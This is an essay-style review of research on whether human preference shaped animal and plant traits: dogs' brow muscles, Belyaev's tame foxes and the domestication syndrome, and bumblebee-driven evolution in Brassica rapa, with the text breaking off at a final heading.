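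A simpler explanation for babies' looks is that the brain and eyes develop earlier than the rest of the face, so a young ape has a rounder face and relatively larger eyes than an adult, whether or not anyone finds this appealing. Adults who were drawn to such faces may have raised more children. In that case, the preference evolved to fit the babies, and the babies' large eyes are a byproduct of how heads grow.

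## Dogs' eyebrows: anatomy, behaviour and adoption records

Dogs' raised eyebrows are probably the best-known example of a trait said to have evolved because people like it. Shelter dogs seem to find homes sooner if they raise their inner brows more often, and dogs have a muscle for this that grey wolves seem to lack. Researchers concluded from these findings that people had favoured expressive dogs during domestication, and that this preference had shaped the muscle. Anatomists have since found the same muscle in coyotes and several other wild relatives of the dog, which makes it more likely that wolves lost it than that dogs gained it.

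The levator anguli oculi medialis, or brow muscle for short, runs from the midline of the forehead to the inner half of the upper eyelid and lifts the inner end of the brow.

### Adoption from four British shelters

Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, studied the adoption of dogs from shelters. ("Paedomorphic" means having the features of the young.) Unlike people who rate photographs of puppies, adopters have to live with the dog they choose. At four British shelters, an experimenter stood in front of each dog's kennel with one hand held out while a camera recorded the dog for two minutes. Coders then counted the dog's facial movements with DogFACS, a system for describing what each muscle visibly does without interpreting what the dog might be feeling. The researchers analysed only bull breeds, the most common group,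 to reduce differences between breeds. They also recorded how many days each dog waited for a home.

There were 29 such dogs. The researchers left out two that had waited 82 and 87 days, on the grounds that something unusual had probably delayed them. Among the other 27, dogs that raised their inner brows more often tended to leave sooner. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.501. The researchers also fitted a curve:

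days in shelter = 114.12 × (brow raises)^−0.515

It predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raises its brows 5 times in two minutes, 35 days for 10 times and 28 days for 15. Each doubling of the number of raises cuts the predicted wait by 30%, so each additional raise saves fewer days than the one before.

These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers tested 12 variables against waiting time, including ear movements, licking and age. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.004. The brow raise had a p-value of 0.008, and the researchers acknowledge that no variable would have passed the corrected threshold. The fitted curve had a lower p-value, but they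 chose its shape after looking at the data. They also left out the two dogs with the longest waits, which is questionable because waiting time was the outcome they were studying.

Dogs that wagged their tails for longer were adopted later (0.424). Waller and colleagues took this as a sign that adopters care more about a juvenile face than about friendliness. But this result fails the same correction, and the researchers saw very little relationship between wagging and waiting time when they plotted the data. The brow-raise finding is stronger, but it also needs a second, larger study with the hypothesis fixed in advance.

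If adopters do respond to the brow movement, it isn't clear why. They may like how it makes the eyes look larger and more babylike. But it also resembles the movement people make when they are sad, and it may expose more of the white of the eye. Waller and colleagues discuss all three possibilities but can't distinguish between them with their data.

Waller and colleagues used adoption as a stand-in for choices that people made thousands of years ago, when a wolf that people tolerated or fed might have raised more young. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the shelter records can't test it. Being adopted sooner doesn't in itself lead a dog to have more puppies, and a dog that the shelter has sterilised can't have any more. The records also can't show whether puppies inherit their parents' tendency to raise their brows.

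### Dissecting dogs and wolves

*Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (Kaminski, Waller and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs of past selection by comparing dogs with their closest living relatives. The researchers dissected the faces of four wild grey wolves and six dogs: a Labrador, a bloodhound, a Chihuahua, a German shepherd, a Siberian husky and a mongrel. The faces were much alike except around the eyes. The dogs generally had a distinct brow muscle, where the wolves had only scant fibres in connective tissue and sometimes a tendon. A second muscle, which pulls the outer corner of the eyelids towards the ear, was thinner in the wolves and missing in one of the four.

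Kaminski and colleagues contradict themselves about the husky. They write in the text that it lacks the outer-corner muscle, but their table lists that muscle as present in every dog and the brow muscle as absent in the husky. The discrepancy matters because they describe the brow muscle in their abstract as "uniformly present in dogs but not in wolves". If the table is right, one of the six dogs was an exception, and it belonged to an old breed more closely related to wolves than many other breeds are.

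*Variation of Facial Musculature between Wolves and Domestic Dogs* (Burrows, Diogo and colleagues, 2017), a conference abstract by four of the same researchers, is also less clear-cut about the wolves. It covers six dogs, four grey wolves and a red wolf, and reports that the wolves varied in the presence and size of both muscles. In the 2019 paper, no grey wolf has a separate brow muscle.

Kaminski and colleagues also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood facing them. The median dog raised its inner brows 10 times and the median wolf twice. Coders graded each raise on a five-step intensity scale. Dogs and wolves did not differ reliably in how often they made the weakest movements, but only dogs made any at the top two levels. So wolves can raise their inner brows, though apparently less often and less far than dogs. The review *The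 Complexity of Communication in Mammals* still described wolves in 2026 as unable to raise them.

Kaminski and colleagues inferred from the anatomy and the films that people had "consciously or unconsciously" preferred dogs that made the movement and cared for them more. In Darwin's terms, this would mostly be unconscious selection. They also considered other reasons for this preference. People use their eyebrows to stress words, so a dog with mobile brows might have seemed to be taking part in a conversation. Or people may have liked to see the whites of a dog's eyes. In one experiment, children and adults preferred stuffed animals with visible whites.

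All of these explanations assume that dogs changed rather than wolves, which a comparison of the two species can't establish. If dogs have a muscle that wolves lack, the dissections would look the same whether dogs gained it or wolves lost it.

### Working out which animal changed

Biologists can often settle such questions by looking at more distant relatives. If a trait is present in several branches of a family that separated long ago, those branches probably inherited it from a common ancestor. Each branch could have evolved it independently, but that would require more changes. Biologists call the preference for the history with the fewest changes parsimony.

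The first such relative was the African wild dog. According to Scientific American's *Puppy-Dog Eyes in Wild Canines Spark Rethink on Dog Evolution*, the anatomist Heather Smith and her colleagues dissected one that had died at Phoenix Zoo. Both eye muscles were about as large as in domestic dogs. One animal is a small sample, but Smith thought it unlikely that such a well-developed muscle was peculiar to that individual. Anne Burrows, one of the researchers behind the 2019 paper, wondered whether "wolves are the ones that lost them".

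For *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024), Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues dissected ten coyotes from Texas. All ten had a distinct brow muscle, similar in size and orientation to a dog's. Coyotes sometimes interbreed with dogs, which could have given them the muscle, so the researchers analysed the ancestry of four of the animals. They found no significant dog ancestry, though all four were part red wolf.

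The most distant relatives come from South America. For *Beyond Domestication* (2026), de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues dissected 12 animals that had died on Brazilian roads: four pampas foxes, two hoary foxes, four crab-eating foxes and two maned wolves. All 12 had both muscles. Their ancestors separated from the line leading to wolves and dogs about 9 to 10 million years ago, long before humans existed.

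A simplified family tree shows how the findings fit together:

```
 ┌──────────────── South American species: present
─┤   ┌──────────── African wild dog: present
 └───┤   ┌──────── coyote: present
     └───┤   ┌──── grey wolf: reduced or absent
         └───┤
             └──── dog: present
```

If the common ancestor of all these animals had the muscle, a single loss in grey wolves explains the whole tree. If that ancestor lacked the muscle, and the muscle never disappeared once it had evolved, it must have evolved four times, in the South American species, African wild dogs, coyotes and dogs.

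In a simpler version of the idea that dogs gained the muscle, the line leading to wolves and dogs could have lost it after coyotes branched off about a million years ago, and dogs could then have regained it. A loss in wolves alone is still a much simpler explanation. It takes one change instead of two, which would not be decisive by itself, but it also doesn't require dogs to have rebuilt the muscle in the same place within about 33,000 years, the estimate of their age that Cunningham and colleagues use.

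The tree also leaves out interbreeding between wolves, coyotes and dogs, which can pass a trait from one branch to another. And dogs may descend from an extinct population of wolves whose faces nobody can examine. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out an effect of domestication on the muscle.

Other researchers have described the muscle in servals, tigers, camels, horses and bowhead whales. No one attributes its presence in bowhead whales to human preference, and whatever it does for a whale or a tiger doesn't depend on people seeing it.

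### Foxes and the missing wolves

Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, dissected two dogs, three coyotes, two grey foxes, two red foxes and an Arctic fox. Their table lists the brow muscle as present in all the dogs and coyotes and absent in all five foxes, and they count the absence of both muscles in foxes among their most notable findings. De Souza‐Junior and colleagues cite the paper as documenting both muscles in foxes, with differences in how robust and distinct they are, but its results do not support that reading.

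The confusion is understandable, because Sexton and colleagues also conclude that the muscles occur with some variation "throughout the canid family". Their descriptions of individual animals are less certain than either statement. In the grey foxes, they could not distinguish a brow muscle from the ring of muscle that closes the eye, and thought that any separate muscle must be very weak. The Arctic fox specimen was slightly degraded and had something of similar size in a lower position. They counted one coyote as having the muscle, although one side of its head was damaged and the muscle on the other side was indistinct.

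If these foxes do lack the brow muscle, the argument about dogs changes little. Red, Arctic and grey foxes split from the lineage leading to dogs before the South American species did. (The South American "foxes" are closer to wolves than to red foxes.) The muscle could have evolved after these foxes branched off, or they could have lost it. Either way, an ancestor that dogs share with maned wolves probably had it millions of years before domestication.

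A more serious gap is in the evidence on the grey wolf, the one animal in the tree that is supposed to have changed. Cunningham and colleagues dissected no wolves and relied on the four that Kaminski and colleagues described. Two of those came from Michigan, where members of the dog family have interbred a good deal, so they may not be typical of grey wolves elsewhere. De Souza‐Junior and colleagues also point out that freezing, formaldehyde and a dissector's experience with such delicate fibres can affect whether anyone recognises the muscle.

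Researchers would now learn more from dissecting a few dozen wolves of known ancestry, using the same methods they use on dogs and coyotes, than from studying another wild species. They might find that the muscle is small in wolves rather than missing. Adam Hartstone-Rose, another of the 2019 researchers, seems to lean towards this view. He told Live Science, for *'Puppy eyes' didn't evolve just for humans, study of wild dogs finds*, that it is "not really that these muscles either exist or don't exist". If the muscle is only smaller in wolves, researchers would need to explain the difference in size, and neither "gain" nor "loss" would quite describe it.

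Hartstone-Rose suggests that wolves may have lost or reduced the eyebrow muscle because they often hunt among trees and rocks, where they can't see one another's faces, and so rely more on sound and scent. African wild dogs hunt on open savanna, where a silent visual signal might be more useful. The change in wolves may also have happened by chance, without giving them any advantage. Their numbers fell severely around the end of the last ice age, after dogs had separated from them, and small populations can lose traits this way.

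### Brows that follow the eyes

Even if dogs inherited the muscle from wild ancestors, they might now use it to communicate with people. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* reports an experiment in which dogs moved their faces more when a person faced them than when the person turned away. The effect was strongest for raising the inner brow and showing the tongue, and visible food made no such difference. This suggests that the dogs were directing the movements at the person, but the brow raise could also be a side effect of looking up at a face, which a dog has less reason to do when the person's back is turned.

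In *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) tested whether dogs raise their brows to influence people. They trained 21 pet dogs, 20 of them Labradors, to wait at a window for food or a toy. In one version, a woman sat behind the window, smiled at the dog and handed over the reward. In the other, there was no person and a machine delivered it. If dogs raise their brows to influence people, they should do it more when they can see a person, but these dogs did it more in front of the machine.

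The researchers then examined 95 three-second clips for eye movements as well. They recorded 211 events involving the brow, the eyes or both. The eyes moved in 198 of these (94%), always while the brow rose or stayed tense. In the other 13, the brow rose without any eye movement. Bremhorst and colleagues concluded that the raise is mainly a by-product of looking around. With no face to watch, the dogs probably looked around more.

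The experiment had some flaws. All the dogs met the machine first, so they were more used to the set-up by the time they saw the woman, though the researchers found no sign that brow raising declined during either version. The woman also sat at about the height of the dogs' heads, so they hardly needed to look up at her. A standing person might have produced the opposite result, also only because of where the dogs had to look.

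That possibility undermines the comparison between dogs and wolves in the 2019 films. Dogs look at human faces more than wolves do. The wolves probably also had larger enclosures and could stay further from the stranger, while shelter dogs may be short of human company. All this would make the dogs look up, and so raise their brows, more often. It less obviously explains why only dogs made the strongest movements, unless dogs that stand close to a person have to look up at a steeper angle. A better developed muscle could also explain those movements.

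The adoption study has the same problem, because its experimenter was also standing. A dog that kept glancing up at her would have scored high on brow raises. Perhaps visitors prefer dogs that look at them, and the brow raises are just a by-product of looking up. To separate the effects of gaze and brow movement, researchers would have to record both, or show people films of the same dog with the brow movement edited out.

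Still, the title of Bremhorst and colleagues' paper goes a little further than their evidence. They measured when dogs raise their brows, not how people respond. A movement that accompanies every glance can affect an observer even if the dog makes it only to see. If people had fed the dogs whose glances looked most appealing, and those dogs had passed on stronger brow muscles, selection could have favoured a movement that no dog used to communicate. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that dogs raise their brows to communicate, but it doesn't show whether people's responses shaped dogs.

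### Dogs and wolves raised alike

The shelter dogs and park wolves had led very different lives. At the Wolf Science Center in Austria, staff raise both species by hand and keep them in small groups with daily human contact. For *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour*, Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues (2025) filmed 11 wolves and 11 dogs there while women the animals knew crouched at the fence and greeted them for a minute.

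The dogs raised their inner brows for longer than the wolves despite a similar upbringing, even though the researchers counted only the time when an animal was close and its face was visible. Of the 12 eye, nose and mouth movements the researchers analysed, only the brow raise clearly differed between the species, though one upper-lip movement differed marginally. The ears differed more. Wolves held theirs forward for longer, and dogs more often turned theirs or held them down, which other studies have linked to uncertainty or submission.

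The dogs also gazed at the women more, so the eye-movement explanation still applies. A coder who didn't know which species each woman was greeting found that the women made more frequent and more intense facial expressions towards dogs, and smiled for longer. The women were supposed to treat both species as similarly as possible, and they knew that cameras were filming them.

This could mean that people respond warmly to something dogs do, or equally that dogs respond to warmer people, either during that minute or after years of such greetings. Capitain and colleagues could not tell who was influencing whom. Even animals raised under the same rules may have been brought up differently, if people can't help smiling more at a dog. A future study could have the person wear a mask, or play back a recorded face, so that both species saw the same thing.

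### Faster muscles

Domestication may also have affected how quickly dogs' faces move. Fast-twitch muscle fibres contract quickly, while slow-twitch fibres can stay contracted for longer. In *Evolutionary divergence of facial muscle physiology between domestic dogs and wolves* (2024), Burrows, Smith and colleagues examined facial muscle from six dogs and four wolves. Almost all the fibres in the dogs were fast-twitch, compared with less than half in the wolves.

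That large difference has little to do with eyebrows, because the samples came from a muscle that pulls back the corner of the mouth and from the muscle that surrounds the lips. The researchers did no statistical tests because they had so few animals. They suggest that people may have favoured quick facial expressions, but also that the difference may be related to barking, which is common in adult dogs but not in adult wolves. A bark needs short, quick movements, while a wolf has to hold its lips in position through a long howl.

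The 2017 abstract also makes the result harder to trust. In it, Burrows and colleagues reported that fast-twitch fibres dominated in both species and that dogs had more slow-twitch fibres than wolves, which would let dogs hold an expression for longer. The later finding is the reverse. Different muscles or laboratory methods might explain the conflict, but until someone establishes why the results differ, the fibres are weak evidence for any account of domestication. The animal behaviour researcher Claudia Fugazza, commenting on this line of work to Inverse, thought it too early to claim that the difference has anything to do with communication.

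### What domestication could still have done

People may have helped dogs to keep a muscle that wolves were losing. This explanation fits the family tree, but supporting it requires evidence that dogs would otherwise have lost the muscle too. Coyotes have kept it, although people don't adopt them. If the muscle helps an animal to see, or has almost no disadvantages, human preference isn't needed to explain why dogs still have it.

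People may instead have strengthened a muscle that dogs' ancestors already had. The best evidence for this is that only dogs made very intense brow raises in the 2019 films. Sexton and colleagues also noticed thin extra strands of muscle around the brow ridge in both of their dogs and in none of the other animals. This difference would be interesting if it held up, but two dogs are a very small sample, especially for such a variable species. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the coyote's muscle was similar to a dog's, although they had only one dog to compare it with.

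Another possibility is that domestication changed dogs' behaviour but not the muscle. Dogs that paid more attention to people may have got more food, or learned more easily what people wanted. If their descendants look at faces more, their brows will also move more, making the raised brow a byproduct of selection for attention. Kaminski and colleagues acknowledged that flexible eyebrows might be a side product of selection for dogs that respond to human communication. This explanation currently fits the behavioural evidence at least as well as a preference for large or sad eyes, and it requires no change in anatomy.

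Facial muscles seldom fossilise, so researchers would have to test these possibilities in living animals. They could measure brow raising in dogs and their grown puppies to see how heritable it is. They could also follow free-ranging dogs, which choose their own mates, and record whether those that raise their brows more get more food from people and rear more young. None of the studies described above did either. Kaminski and colleagues proposed looking for the same changes in foxes that people have bred for tameness alone, to distinguish a preference for expressive faces from a general preference for friendly animals.

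## Breeding experiments with foxes and flowering plants

Nobody recorded which wolves people fed thousands of years ago, so researchers who study living dogs have to guess who chose them and why. In a selection experiment, researchers choose which individuals will breed, or let an animal choose, and then follow the descendants for several generations. This removes much of the guesswork, because they know who made the choice and can keep an unselected line to see what would have changed without selection.

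In the most famous experiment of this kind, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness and reportedly got floppy ears as well. Kaminski and colleagues proposed to examine these foxes. A less famous experiment, in which bumblebees chose among mustard plants, is a better guide to how a trait can spread by attracting help.

### Belyaev's foxes

Darwin noticed that domestic animals of different species tend to share features their wild relatives lack, such as drooping ears and patchy coats. Biologists now call this pattern the domestication syndrome, though they disagree about which traits belong to it. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) compared ten published lists of these traits and found none that was on all ten. Coat colour was on eight, and brain size and jaw length were on seven each.

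Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness had caused the whole pattern. In 1959 he began testing this in Siberia with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes (a dark form of the red fox) from Soviet fur farms. His team reached into each fox's cage, scored how the animal reacted, and bred from roughly the least fearful tenth. They also kept an unselected line and bred another for aggression.

Within about ten generations, some of the tame foxes were seeking human attention. The researchers also reported traits they hadn't selected for: floppy ears, turned-up tails, white patches, a longer breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces.

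If tameness brought the other changes with it, some features people find endearing in dogs, such as floppy ears, could have arisen as byproducts, without anyone preferring them.

### How selection on one trait changes another

The breeder's equation gives the response in the trait that the breeder selects. A related formula gives the correlated response, which is the change this causes in a second trait:

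CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the selection intensity, or how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in the first trait. The h terms are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the genetic differences that raise one trait also tend to raise the other. The standard deviation of the second trait, σ₂, can be left out if we measure the response in standard deviations.

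In an invented example, a breeder selects foxes for tameness with an intensity of 1.4, which is about what breeding from the tamest fifth would give. The square roots of the heritabilities are 0.6 for tameness and 0.5 for ear floppiness, and the genetic correlation is 0.3. The ears then change by

1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.126 standard deviations per generation.

Tameness changes four times as fast as the ears, by 1.4 × 0.6² = 0.504 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, the ears have shifted by 1.26 standard deviations if nothing else changes. If the genetic correlation were zero, the ears wouldn't shift at all, however strictly the breeder selected for tameness.

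A genetic correlation between two traits can arise in two main ways. One variant may affect both traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Or separate variants may lie close together on a chromosome, so that offspring usually inherit both, which is called linkage. Linkage tends to break down over generations as chromosomes exchange segments. Much of the argument about the foxes is over whether such a correlation existed and, if so, which kind.

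### The neural crest hypothesis

In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that pleiotropy explains the syndrome. Their hypothesis concerns neural crest cells, which form beside an early embryo's developing spinal cord and then migrate through the body. They give rise to pigment cells, much of the face and part of the adrenal glands, and they contribute to the teeth and the cartilage of the ears.

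The adrenal glands, part of the body's stress system, release stress hormones. Some animals may be less fearful because fewer neural crest cells formed or reached their destinations, leaving this system smaller or slower to mature. If so, people who keep the calmer animals unknowingly select for this shortage of cells, which could also leave parts of the coat without pigment, weaken the ears and shorten the jaw.

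This idea is attractive because it explains several odd changes at once without assuming that anyone wanted them. But it depends on the changes being real and having come from selection for tameness. The fox experiment was the main evidence for both.

### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

Belyaev started with farm foxes, as he correctly said, though popular accounts often call them wild. Lord and colleagues traced them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton founded the first fox farm in 1887, after others had repeatedly failed to breed foxes in captivity. Dalton bred for jet-black fur and Oulton for white barring. In 1928 Leo Frank, who ran a farm on the island, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian fur industry. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms.

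These foxes were unusually friendly, and some already had the features that later made the Siberian foxes famous. Breeders on the island deliberately selected for white markings, and noticed that crossing two white-marked foxes occasionally produced animals that held their heads tilted. Belyaev later described the same trait in his own foxes, so the white patches in Siberia probably had the same genetic cause as those in Canada.

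The experiment could still have made existing traits more common. Lord and colleagues collected the published frequencies:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The floppy ears, perhaps the most endearing of the reported changes, hardly differ between the two lines. Patches and tails differ more, though the original reports gave no statistical significance for any of these differences. The tails may not have changed shape. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a fox excited to see people may hold its tail up more often.

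A modest genetic correlation could produce an increase in white patches of about this size. Suppose each fox has an underlying tendency towards patches, this tendency follows a bell curve, and patches appear only above a threshold. For the share of patched foxes to rise from 1% to 12%, the average tendency must then rise by 1.15 standard deviations, which would take about nine generations at the rate in the invented example.

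But chance could also produce it. In a hypothetical population that loses genetic diversity as fast as an ideal population of 50 breeding animals, the frequency of a variant that starts at 10% will typically drift up or down by about 9 percentage points in ten generations. Lord and colleagues point out that the foxes had been through at least three population bottlenecks, in Canada, on the way to Russia and at the start of the experiment.

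They proposed three criteria that a trait must meet to count as part of the syndrome. It should appear, or rapidly become more common, when selection for tameness begins. It should be significantly more common in the selected population. Within that population, tamer individuals should be more likely to have it. They looked at foxes and seven other mammals and found no species in which the reported traits met all three criteria. They found no published data on the third criterion for foxes, so whether the fox traits meet it is unknown.

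They also raised the possibility that the foxes were selected partly for their looks, which the experiment is famous for ruling out. Belyaev's team knew which traits they were looking for and could see them while scoring behaviour. If they unconsciously gave a fox with a white blaze a slightly better score, they were selecting for its looks as well as its tameness. This matters for the question of care, since the patches would then have spread partly because people liked or expected them.

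### The replies

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder responded in *Straw Foxes* (2020). According to Gleeson and Wilson's summary in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023), she argued that evidence of the syndrome in the founding foxes can't refute its existence, because foxes may have first developed it on the Canadian farms. Gleeson and Wilson accept this, but add that the traits' earlier presence weakens the claim that Belyaev's selection produced them. Zeder's argument is also less helpful for the white patches than for the friendliness, because Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings.

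In *The domestication of the larynx* (2024), Raffaela Lesch and Fitch defend the experiment on other grounds, noting that the Russian team knew about the foxes' history and compared the tame foxes with unselected ones from the same founders. This is the strongest reply to the historical criticism, because Canadian ancestry can't explain a difference between two lines if both have it.

It doesn't rule out drift, because two lines with the same ancestors can still drift apart, as the two flocks of Leicester sheep may have done. Later genetic work makes severe drift somewhat less likely. Rando, one of the researchers who compared farm-bred foxes, told the University of Illinois that the Siberian populations were among the most genetically diverse in captivity, probably because of careful breeding. But a population that is diverse overall can still drift at the few genes that affect its coat.

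Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson (2020) argued in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that Lord and colleagues had defined the syndrome too narrowly, because the three criteria exclude changes that nearly all domestic animals share. They defended a small core of traits, listed in the reply to their paper as behaviour, body size, brain size and colour, but agreed that there was little evidence for pleiotropy.

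In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) replied that even this smaller syndrome relies on poor comparisons. Researchers who reported smaller brains in domestic horses had compared them with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses and so aren't truly wild. Others had compared domestic sheep with a wild species that separated from the sheep's closest wild relative over a million years ago. Tameness is common to domestic animals partly because people use it to decide which animals count as domestic. Lord and colleagues also noted that researchers have rarely worked out how much two populations would differ after the same period apart without domestication.

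The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither thinks the fox experiment has shown that a single genetic mechanism causes floppy ears, white patches and friendliness. They mainly disagree about whether a short list of changes, which vary by species, should be called a syndrome.

### What the genes show

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, examined the genetic evidence in more detail. Several studies have found signs of past selection near genes that affect neural crest cells. In the foxes, these include two genes in the *Wnt* family. But *Wnt* genes help to build nearly every part of the body, so selection could have favoured a change in them for many other reasons. The paper compares calling such genes "neural crest genes" to calling anything French "Paris-associated", which is true but uninformative.

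The hypothesis requires particular gene variants that both make an animal tamer and change its coat or ears. It is not enough for a gene to have several functions. In chickens, early crosses suggested that the same places on the chromosomes affected several domestication traits. Further generations of crossing separated neighbouring stretches of chromosome and showed that these were distinct places, close enough together that the traits had been inherited together (linkage).

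Rats offer a more direct test, because Belyaev's programme also selected them for tameness. Lord and colleagues cite a study that crossed these rats and mapped the chromosome regions associated with each trait. White spotting was not associated with the same regions as tameness. The genetic correlation between at least these two traits may therefore be close to zero, though such studies can miss genes with small effects.

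Lesch and Fitch suggest testing the hypothesis on the larynx, which nobody has used to support it. Neural crest cells form most of the thyroid cartilage, the large cartilage at the front of the larynx, so domestic animals should have a different larynx from their wild relatives. Lesch and Fitch know of no systematic comparison. The test would be useful but lenient, because they would accept a change in either direction, since too many neural crest cells can also stunt the larynx. Some difference in shape or size is likely between any two populations that have lived apart for thousands of years.

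### Disrupted reproduction

Gleeson and Wilson think that a domestication syndrome exists but that tameness isn't its main cause. Captivity changes reproduction in similar ways for many species. Males fight less for mates, females have fewer males to choose from, and people supply food and keep predators away. Captivity also puts females under stress, which reduces the number and survival of their young, so females that cope better leave more descendants. These pressures could produce similar changes across species without a shared genetic mechanism.

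Their best example is an experiment that Helen King and Henry Donaldson began with wild Norway rats about a century ago. Only six of the 20 wild females bred in captivity, and nearly all of those six failed to suckle their young. The researchers gave some litters to tame albino foster mothers. Over 25 generations, the rats became fertile and lost their fear of people, although King wrote that nobody had tried to tame them. Piebald, hooded and albino coats appeared, as did a short-tailed form.

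This is nearly pure unconscious selection, since caging alone favoured calm rats. But it doesn't separate selection for tameness from selection for reproduction, because the calmest rats were presumably also the best mothers. The new coat colours may simply result from inbreeding, which is common in small closed colonies and brings out rare colours that need a copy of a variant from each parent.

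According to Gleeson and Wilson, traits of the syndrome also appeared in the foxes bred for aggression, and their skulls differed very little from those of the tame line. If so, Belyaev's idea that selection for tameness produces these traits can't be the whole explanation.

Gleeson and Wilson's proposal predicts that the changes will vary with how each species reproduces. Horns should shrink in species whose males fight with them, for example. The proposal could also apply to animals that nobody has bred, such as urban foxes and raccoons. But because it involves four kinds of pressure that act differently on males and females, it could explain many results after the fact, and Gleeson and Wilson acknowledge that it will be harder to test than selection for tameness alone.

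### Flowers that bees and flies chose

*Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators* (Gervasi and Schiestl, 2017) describes an experiment on *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips and Chinese cabbage. Researchers in Zurich used a fast-growing strain that initially needed pollen from another plant to set seed. They put one plant from each of 108 seed families into each of three groups, and each group consisted of three separate lines of 36 plants. Bumblebees pollinated one group, hoverflies pollinated another, and the researchers pollinated randomly chosen plants in the third by hand.

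In each generation, the researchers arranged the 36 plants of a line in a square inside a flight cage. They released five insects one at a time, let each visit up to three plants, and used each insect only once. Then they counted the seeds. A plant that had produced a quarter of its line's seeds supplied about a quarter of the next 36 plants. The insects' choices of flowers therefore directly affected the makeup of the next generation, though neither the insects nor the plants could have intended that.

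After nine generations of this, the researchers crossed the lines within each group to remove the effects of inbreeding, and measured the offspring:

| Average in generation 11 | Bumblebees | Hoverflies | By hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Height (cm) | 33.2 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| Total scent (picograms per flower per hour, per litre of air) | 4,111 | 2,286 | 2,410 |
| *p*-Anisaldehyde, one scent compound (same units) | 15.2 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
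| Petal area that reflects ultraviolet light | 49.8% | 42.5% | 41.6% |

The bumblebee plants had become taller and much more fragrant, and their petals reflected more ultraviolet light, which bees can see. The researchers then put a bumblebee plant next to a hoverfly plant and let a single insect choose between them. Bumblebees preferred the bumblebee plants, while hoverflies showed no preference.

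Only 12 to 15 plants in each line received visits, so drift must have been strong. Comparing separate lines helps distinguish selection from drift, which would push each line in its own direction. The three lines in each group came out more like one another than like the lines in other groups, though the match was not perfect. *Rapid genomic evolution in Brassica rapa with bumblebee selection in experimental evolution* reports genetic changes at many places in the genomes of plants from this experiment, and visible changes that were not parallel.

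Some of the changes were probably byproducts. Several scent compounds increased although the researchers detected no direct selection on them, presumably because they shared genes with compounds that the bees favoured. Petal length did not increase even though the bees favoured longer petals. A chooser's preferences are therefore not enough to predict how a population will change, even in a greenhouse where researchers record every visit.

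### Attraction without reward

The bumblebee-pollinated plants did not produce more seeds per fruit as they became more attractive. They could hardly have gained much as a group, because five bees making at most three visits each limited the total to fifteen. A plant with a stronger scent could only take visits from its neighbours. A trait that attracts care can spread this way even if the total amount of care stays the same.

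The bees did not get more nectar either. At the start, every plant produced some. By the ninth generation, plants without nectar had become more common, especially among those that bumblebees pollinated. These plants looked and smelled much like the others and did about as well. Gervasi and Schiestl suggest that the bees tolerated the lack of nectar because they were also collecting pollen. The procedure may also have helped the nectarless plants, because a bee that visits three plants once in its life has little chance to learn which ones to avoid.

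Gervasi and Schiestl emphasise that most of the traits that increased in the bumblebee plants were honest signals, meaning that plants with more of the trait also tended to have more nectar. But the relationship was weak. None of the scent compounds that evolved differences between the groups had a correlation with nectar above 0.15, so a bee that chose plants by scent would have done only slightly better than one that chose at random.

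The hoverfly plants changed differently. Hoverflies visited as many plants as bumblebees did but were worse at transferring pollen, and at first these plants produced far fewer seeds. Because insects pollinated them poorly, selection favoured plants that could fertilise themselves without any insect, and this ability increased fifteenfold over the generations. The plants also became shorter, flowered later and produced less of three scent compounds.

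### Caterpillars on the leaves

A trait that attracts pollinators uses resources that a plant might need for something else. In *Rapid plant evolution driven by the interaction of pollination and herbivory*, Ramos and Schiestl (2019) tested how this trade-off affects evolution. They pollinated plants with bumblebees or by hand, with or without caterpillars of the large white butterfly on the leaves. Each of the four combinations had three lines of 36 plants. After six generations, they grew two more without insects so that damage to the parents would not affect the comparison.

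Again, the plants that had evolved with only bees became more fragrant, and the 80 bees tested clearly preferred them to the rest. Plants that had evolved with both bees and caterpillars did not become detectably more fragrant. Bees liked them less, though still more than the hand-pollinated plants. The bees' preference had a weaker effect when the plants also had to cope with caterpillars.

Ramos and Schiestl think these plants diverted resources from flowers to chemical defence. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the link between defence and scent needs more study. In the first generation, caterpillars also shortened the bees' visits, which averaged 79 seconds on infested plants and 96 seconds on the others. Shorter visits may have delivered less pollen, which would explain why the plants with both insects became better at fertilising themselves.

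In *Bee-pollination promotes rapid divergent evolution in plants growing in different soils* (Dorey and Schiestl, 2024), plants evolved faster in the richer of two soils, especially when pollinated by bumblebees, and became more attractive to them. Plants in poor soil may lack the resources to produce more scent, even if bees prefer it.

### A breeder with a goal and bees without one

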